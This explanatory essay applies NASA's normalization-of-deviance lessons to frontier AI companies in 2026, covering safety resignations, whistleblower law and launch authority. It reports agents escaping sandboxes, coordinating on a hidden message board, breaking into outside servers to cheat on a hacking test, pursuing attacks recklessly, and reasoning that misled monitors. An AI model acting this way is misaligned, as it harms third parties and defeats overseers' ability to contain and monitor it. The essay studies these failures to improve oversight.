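Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause that allowed this. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, signed by executives including Altman. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from them.

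These agreements were the kind of open threat that Ashforth and Anand expected to fail. They kept some people quiet for a time, but they also turned a former employee's private doubts into a public scandal about the company. Outsiders don't know how many people signed and said nothing, so the cases that became public probably make the threat look less effective than it was. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them.

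On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed it by name, and six others signed anonymously. The letter asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support open criticism. It also asked them to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

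The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it protects people who report crimes, and most of the dangers that worried them involved no crime. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. In September Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

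The objectors of 2024 won the right to speak after they left. They did not win any say over what OpenAI released.

### Departures and doubts in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that he left the industry.

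Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He said researchers saw the dangers clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This former insider's account of the race argument supports the idea that people at these companies accept the danger without denying it.

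Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day, speaking for himself and not the company, that "Jacob is correct here." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He did not try to coax or isolate Coxon in his answer. But a company can also absorb an objection by agreeing with it and continuing the work, which leaves the objector with nothing more to tell colleagues.

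David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he called for the rigor of a nuclear plant. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

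Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. NASA engineers took each safe return as evidence that the next launch would be safe, whereas Robinson described a company that expected some failures and treated them as part of learning, so even a failure might not interrupt the routine.

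He also wrote that he was among the company's longest-serving employees, though he had worked there for less than four years. When so few employees have been there longer, each departure removes a large part of what the staff remember about earlier standards.

OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny also notes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had parted ways with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch's report on Robinson's resignation did not connect it to those departures. Such cases are hard to judge from outside because a company has good reasons to protect its secrets but can also use confidentiality rules to punish dissent. Anand told the University of Arkansas that some executives write ethics codes to stop employees from wronging the company rather than to stop wrongdoing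 on its behalf.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Later that month, a survey suggested that silence was far more common than resignation. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing shares.

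Movchan Agency, a communications agency, ran the survey, and agencies often publish surveys to attract attention. Its respondents were "AI workers," a label that could cover a researcher at OpenAI or a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the 82% would include someone who had let an exaggerated sales claim pass. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people at frontier companies have suppressed a worry about safety. The reasons respondents gave are more informative, because OpenAI's old exit terms exploited one of them, the fear of losing shares.

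On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Neither company dismissed these doubts. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

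### What leaving does

A resignation can warn outsiders more convincingly than a statement from a current employee. Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his family's wealth, which is hard to explain unless he believed what he said. Leaving also makes it easier to speak. In response to Coxon's post, Hubinger publicly admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. But the field moves so fast that former employees' knowledge of the company goes out of date within months.

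Leaving also changes the group that remains. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests that some cults become more fervent after a prophecy fails partly because the members with the most doubts leave first. The average belief of those who stay then goes up even if nobody changes their mind. The economist Albert Hirschman similarly argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that if the people who care most about quality leave first, an organization loses the critics who were most likely to improve it.

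An invented example shows how much a few people can matter. Suppose that 12 people review each new model, and that three of them are worried enough to have a 30% chance each of objecting to a doubtful test result. The other nine have a 5% chance each. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one person objects is

1 − 0.7^3 × 0.95^9 ≈ 0.78

If the three worried reviewers resign and the company replaces them with people like the other nine, it becomes

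1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

The value of staying then depends on how often objections change decisions. If half of them do, the three worried reviewers alter the outcome in about 16 of every 100 doubtful cases. If only one in 50 does, they alter fewer than one. The example overstates the value of staying, because people who stay can learn to keep quiet, as the Greek managers did.

The evidence so far does not show that resignations have left staff who all think alike. Axios found widespread doubts at both companies more than two months after Coxon left. However, new and more alarming models may have created doubters faster than resignations removed them. Departures can also move critics from one company to another. Leike, a safety researcher and critic of OpenAI, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

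Bengio's advice therefore makes most sense for someone whose objections have no effect, and least for someone who can delay a launch.

### Who can stop a launch

Many people at NASA had doubts, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that encouraging them to speak up was not enough, because people with little power find it intimidating to contradict a leader or a consensus even when invited to. No safety staff took part in the teleconference before the Challenger launch, and nobody had thought to call them. During Columbia's last flight, safety representatives attended the key meetings but only listened and agreed.

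The board also objected to reviews that required everyone's signature. They looked thorough, but they made no individual accountable.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and confirm that each launch was ready. Only this authority could grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times in a row.

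The board had reason to doubt that NASA would keep such a reform, because it found that managers had gradually undone many of the changes that followed Challenger. Under pressure to save money, NASA moved work to contractors and cut its own safety staff, assuming that the contractors would take over responsibility for safety. In at least one case, one person held three safety posts. Nobody had to decide to abandon the reforms, because each saving looked reasonable on its own, as each decision about the O-rings had.

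The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) warned that the energy NASA brought to safety after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time." It therefore called for NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress, and assigned final responsibility for enforcement to Congress and the White House.

In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching because foam could still come off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them, and the shuttle flew safely in July. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could have taken shelter on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Their objections reached the person in charge, who had to personally accept the risk, whereas the objections to launching Challenger never reached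 NASA's top officials.

Whistleblower laws protect employees who object, but they don't change who makes the decision. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and regularly tell their directors about the reports. That could help with structural secrecy, since a warning could reach directors without each manager having to pass it up.

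SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety incidents, and only when they report to a government authority or inside the company. Robinson, who wrote safety reports, would probably have qualified, but Coxon, who trained models, might not have. Neither man's public statement would have counted as a protected report.

The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive also protects contractors and former staff, and in some cases people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. It does not cover dangers that break no rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would come closer to what the 2024 letter asked for. It would protect people who report a substantial danger to public safety even if nobody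 has broken the law. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In November 2026, after security incidents and pauses in training earlier in the year, OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Thiokol's engineers lost that protection on the night before the launch. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

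A fast halt system helps an objector only if she, or someone who listens to her, can give the order. The people who judge the case for proceeding may be the same people who made it. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has a formal veto. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it.

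| Mechanism | Can it stop a launch that managers want? |
|---|---|
| NASA's technical authority, as the Columbia board designed it | Yes, by refusing a waiver, though the administrator could overrule objections in 2006 |
| OpenAI's stage reviews and safety cases | Only if the company's leaders accept the result |
| OpenAI's halt system | It stops work already running, if someone with authority gives the order |
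| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | In one case, when the company justifies going ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks |
| California's SB 53 and the federal bill | No |
| EU AI Act | Whistleblowers cannot, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

The European Commission is the only body in the table that is independent of the developers and has power over AI models. Its authority to restrict or withdraw a model applies to models on the market, so it may not cover a system that a company keeps for its own staff. The employees in the Axios report were worried about systems of this kind, and anyone who objects to one still has to convince the company.

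## Whether AI companies treat warning signs as normal

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. They stopped some of their work and published accounts of what happened, including what their staff had noticed beforehand. These accounts are the closest AI equivalent of the booster records that Vaughan read. They allow a rough test of Barkett and colleagues' September 2026 argument that AI companies are drifting much as NASA did.

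### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organizational disasters. Two of them, production pressure and structural secrecy, come from Vaughan's account of NASA. The third is false assurance from prior success, the habit of treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, which happens when regulators come to trust a company and stop checking its work themselves.

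Barkett and colleagues take most of their examples from Challenger and the 737 MAX, but they illustrate structural secrecy with Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Its operators could not treat every fault as a crisis, so they had got used to handling small ones informally, without reporting them. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition. Scholars usually follow Perrow and blame the plant's complexity. Barkett and colleagues accept this but add that years of workarounds had left the staff unable to recognize a real emergency.

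Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI companies. Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China, creates the production pressure. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release, people count this in favor of both the model and the tests. Safety teams may record a worrying result but lack the authority to change a release. Expertise builds up inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind each year. The researchers consider AI's position worse than NASA's or Boeing's, because both had mature procedures or long experience to drift away from.

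They say that the burden of proof at AI companies has already shifted to those who urge caution, but they support this with four general works on AI races, three of them from 2018 or earlier. They have better evidence of structural secrecy, because safety researchers who left the companies have described it. The word "erosion" fits poorly, because the field never had much oversight.

Barkett and colleagues admit most of this. They write that the departures, the revised policies and the gap between test scores and real behavior all fit normalization, but that "consistency is not proof," and the same facts would appear if companies were learning under difficult conditions. They add that the full record of a drift toward disaster becomes available only after the disaster. The incidents of 2026 are a partial exception, since the companies opened some of their records after failures well short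 of disaster.

NASA's record suggests checking whether a company classifies an unexpected event as acceptable, carries on, and judges the next event against the worst so far.

### OpenAI, from May to October

OpenAI tests models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can affect. For many tasks in its spring training runs, it switched off internet access and intended the AI agents to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both restrictions soon failed. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, which agents came to use as a message board. On 26 May, an agent used the same service to reach the internet.

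OpenAI staff saw warning signs three times before the agents attacked anyone outside. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI opened a security incident, blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

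On 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. By 11 July they were running commands on servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for ways to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198.

Nobody had classified these events as a loss of control before 19 July, when another alert led OpenAI to investigate. The staff who responded to the crash treated it as a security problem. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance, although others in the company had known about it for more than a month. This closely fits Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy.

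OpenAI's written standard did not change in these weeks, and the agents still had no permission to go online or pool their work. But staff based the decision to restart on whether they had closed the known holes, not on whether agents that had just broken out would look for new ones. NASA's engineers had similarly taken a clean flight after a repair as a sign that the repair had worked.

It is harder to say whether the decision of 27 June was an example of normalization. If the on-call staff reasoned that agents often did this sort of thing and no harm had come of it, they were thinking as NASA's reviewers did. They may also have simply misread one alert. Suppose that a team receives two real alerts a month among many false ones and correctly recognizes nine out of ten real ones. The chance that it dismisses at least one real alert in a year is

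1 − 0.9^24 ≈ 0.92

A competent team would therefore probably make such a mistake within a year even if its standards never slipped. NASA accepted burned seals in formal reviews for more than four years, whereas the investigation at OpenAI came less than eight weeks after the first forbidden internet access.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it responded differently from NASA. It announced its involvement on 21 July, two days after the alert, and later called the incident a "warning shot." It immediately stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models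 intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. But Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

The standard for the next run became stricter. On 27 June, the evaluation continued unless someone decided that it had to stop. For the most severe alerts, responders now have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

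OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is probably optimistic, since the company improved its monitors after learning what to look for. OpenAI conceded in its public summary that some early signals "should have" brought an earlier response, but the technical report published the same day used "could have."

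A second pause followed within weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a research model gained limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. That training now runs without live internet access. In May, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in a similar way, but work continued. If OpenAI had been normalizing the problem, the September case should have seemed more acceptable than the May one.

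By then, however, ignoring such a case would have been riskier for OpenAI, because Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena in August and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The September case also shows that OpenAI's August controls had not fully contained its models.

### Anthropic, from July to October

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations in six of them. In each of the six, Claude's task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had expected the tests to be offline and had told Claude they were, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built them,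 left the internet connection open.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. A week later it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup and not in the model's conduct. It took "cautious optimism" partly from the fact that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

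Anthropic abandoned this classification within six weeks. On 9 September it called the behavior misaligned, because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. It had also restarted the newest model from various points in the record, and in most reruns the model continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic had drawn reassurance from a single good outcome, as NASA did from safe landings, but it then tested whether the model would stop again and published the result.

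The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

One phrase in the assessment resembles NASA's "in-family" label for foam strikes. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were not "categorically new failure modes" because it had reported milder forms of the same behavior, such as an earlier model searching for users' credentials, in the documents it publishes with each model. But the label did not make people at Anthropic less curious. The company wrote that the new cases were more severe than anything it had reported, and it added tests for the behavior.

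In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. Its earlier practice shows that an evaluator independent of the companies can still share their assumptions about what is safe to test.

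*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes Anthropic made over the summer. Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities, briefly paused its own, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. Before each test, partners now have to verify that the environment is sealed. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. In Anthropic's own tests, an automatic monitor blocks escape attempts and alerts a human.

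The same account contains the best evidence of normalization at Anthropic. By spring 2026 the company was building training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged some that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use. Production pressure affected small judgments, as it did at NASA. Yet in April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and restored the flagged ones only after repairs. In February it had discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating. Anthropic took both steps months before the incidents became public.

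In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and gotten around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were "significantly less severe" than the break-ins.

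Anthropic graded new events against a recent worse one, as Mulloy did with the seals, but it did not relax its rules as a result. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations.

| Case | What the company expected | How it classified the case | Whether work stopped | Standard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
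| OpenAI, late May to 8 July | No internet, separate agents | Security problem | Only for repairs | Same on paper, but satisfied by closing known holes |
| OpenAI, July break-ins | The same | "Warning shot" | Yes, in part | Stricter |
| OpenAI, September | No internet | Serious enough to halt its most advanced work | Yes, for 11 days | Stricter |
| Anthropic, four break-ins | No internet | Mainly an operational failure, then misalignment | Yes, cybersecurity tests and some training | Stricter |
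| UK institute's test of Claude | Internet on, actions within scope | Misconduct by the model | Yes, outside tests of unreleased models | Internet off by default |
| Anthropic, October report | Claude would respect restrictions | Minimal impact | Internal evaluations lost live web access | Stricter |

Only OpenAI's response between May and early July resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings. It is also the only response in the table that came before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

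### Evidence against normalization

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the AI field is much more aware of its dangers than NASA was. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post written before the summer's incidents, cites these figures as a warning to AI companies. But unlike NASA's managers, senior people at those companies give alarming estimates. Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. An OpenAI policy paper quotes a call for "extreme caution" by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and supports international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

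NASA's estimates were for one flight, while Hubinger's is for a whole technology over ten years. Even so, it is hard to argue that these people have persuaded themselves that the danger is small. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent drift if the structures that cause it stay in place, though they concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically."

Large safety teams are also evidence of serious concern, but in 2026 they mostly watched work other than evaluations. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and it later wrote that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and internal use of its models, which it considered the riskiest work. Both companies turned off safeguards during the hacking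 tests to measure what the models could do.

This was a serious mistake, but "normalization" describes much of it poorly. NASA's engineers measured the burns on each seal before accepting them. Most people at Anthropic never saw a warning sign to accept, because they thought the tests were sealed and because automated reviews covered only a sample of the records. The break-ins of January and April therefore went unnoticed until the summer. Barry Turner's older idea of "failures of foresight," which Barkett and colleagues cite, fits better. In these failures, people overlook early signs because of what they already believe about a hazard.

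The companies' disclosures are evidence against deliberate concealment, though the evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the July incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. However, Hugging Face had announced an intrusion five days before OpenAI came forward, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. Anthropic contacted two of its first three victims before it went public, and neither had noticed anything.

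Outside investigators also had some access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own findings on the Hugging Face case the same day OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed.

Whether OpenAI's pauses were long enough depends on the comparison, but they look short next to NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents that response as an example. NASA halted the program for 20 months and redesigned the spacecraft, although it was racing the Soviet Union to the moon.

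But that halt followed three deaths, and the summer's break-ins killed nobody. They are more like the cold launch of January 1985, which also caused no deaths. NASA kept flying after that launch, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important work for weeks, so the companies did better than NASA did at the comparable stage.

The post's other lesson, that the side that pauses wins, is weaker. The Soviet Union also suspended crewed flights, for 18 months, after a cosmonaut died in April 1967. The post is more useful on an earlier decision by Anthropic, which had used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to help debug the software that tested the same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own evaluation, and called this a risk it was "actively monitoring." Its decision to proceed with a risk it had identified and recorded is closer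 to NASA's "acceptable risk" than anything in the summer's break-ins.

### Where the analogy with NASA breaks down

Anyone who saw a burned O-ring could tell something had gone wrong, because the design allowed no burning. AI models have no comparable design. Companies train them and then find out what they do. Cheating on tasks is probably the closest equivalent to seal erosion, since every developer knows about it and tries to keep it under control. OpenAI notes that AI systems have done it for at least a decade. During one training run behind the model that led the July attack, agents probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more often, and training reinforced the behavior. But no company had ever set the acceptable amount of cheating at zero, so it is hard to say when anyone departed from a standard.

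Rules about containment are an exception because breaches are easy to recognize. "No internet access" is as clear as "no gas on the seals." The 2026 incidents are therefore a better place to look for normalization than most of what AI companies do, but they may not show how companies treat less clearly defined risks. A company might respond strictly to a breached sandbox while slowly getting used to deception or flattery by its models, for which it has no equally clear rule.

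A safe record is also weaker evidence for AI than it was for the shuttle. NASA flew much the same booster 24 times without a loss, and even that record was compatible with a high rate of loss. Each new AI model is a different system, built to do things the last one could not. Anthropic's figures show six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the British institute's test, where the internet was open by design, Claude Mythos 5 went outside its instructions in about one run in five. The tasks and definitions of misconduct differed, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But a company that saw only the low rate could easily credit its models for safety that came from containment.

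Newer models sometimes behave better than older ones. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An older model's record is a weak guide to whether a newer one will behave better or worse.

They also argue that the opacity of AI makes the analogy more worrying, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. Anthropic found an example when it tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitors accepted this, so they would have missed the most serious of Anthropic's incidents. NASA's engineers misjudged the burned rings even without a misleading explanation.

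Another problem is that Barkett and colleagues selected three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Studying only disasters shows little about how often drift leads to one. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 organizations drift and four of these have a disaster, while only one of the other 600 does. A researcher who studied the five disasters would find drift in four of them. Drifting organizations would have six times the risk of the others, but 99% of them would never have a disaster.

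### Learning, gambling or a justified choice

There are at least three explanations other than normalization for why AI companies proceed. They may be learning from mistakes in a new field. They may be amoral calculators, gambling with a danger they understand. Or they may be right that the world would be worse off if they stopped while others continued. Each explanation suggests a different response to a warning that nobody outside the company knows about.

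| Explanation | What decision-makers privately think | What they do with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | The danger is under control | Continue, and take the next similar warning less seriously |
| Learning | They had misjudged the danger | Tighten the rule, so that the same failure becomes rarer |
| Gambling | The danger is real, but the company gains by going on | Continue, and keep the warning quiet |
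| Justified choice | The danger is real, but stopping would make things worse for everyone | Continue only if they can say why stopping would be worse |

Most of the stops in 2026 came after the Hugging Face case was public, when every explanation predicts some caution. Anthropic's freeze in April is more informative because no outsider was pressing for it, and it supports the learning explanation. However, the evidence for the freeze comes from Anthropic, which published the story in August, when it wanted to show that it had been careful. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a similar step, in which OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed behavior that its earlier tests had missed, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's handling of the alert of 27 June is evidence against the learning explanation.

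The idea that companies made a justified choice to accept the risk explains the incidents least well. A company can defend testing a model's hacking ability with safeguards off, because it needs to know what the model can do. But Anthropic intended its tests to run offline, and it believes that its break-ins would not have happened if they had. Nobody responsible for the tests knew that the connection was open, so nobody weighed its danger against the benefits. Such weighing may still justify the larger decision to build these models.

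More than one explanation can therefore apply to the same company. A chief executive may have thought hard about the race while an on-call engineer gets used to alarms, and neither has to know what the other is thinking.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need internal records from before anyone knew how events would turn out. Logs of safety alerts would be especially useful. If normalization is occurring, the share of alerts that staff dismiss should grow as months pass without incident, and should be higher in the weeks before a launch. Researchers would need about 430 alerts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dismissals from 90% to 95% at the 5% significance level. Because a rise could also mean that the alarms had become less accurate, outside reviewers should judge a sample of the alerts again without knowing their dates.

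Managers' private risk estimates would help show whether a company is gambling. If managers told each other that a model was dangerous while telling the public it was safe, the company would look more like Boeing than NASA. If companies are instead making a justified choice, we would expect them to write down in advance what would make them stop, and to keep to it even when stopping hurts the company and nobody is watching. Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing former employees' accounts with the dates of policy revisions and rivals' releases. These accounts come disproportionately from people who were unhappy enough to leave, so they would need checking against the memories of people who stayed.

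Access to AI companies' records has so far depended mostly on the companies' consent, unlike Vaughan's access to NASA's records. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets staff share confidential information with the investigators. It also covers records from outside the period of the break-ins, where a gradual change in what staff were willing to accept would be easiest to see.
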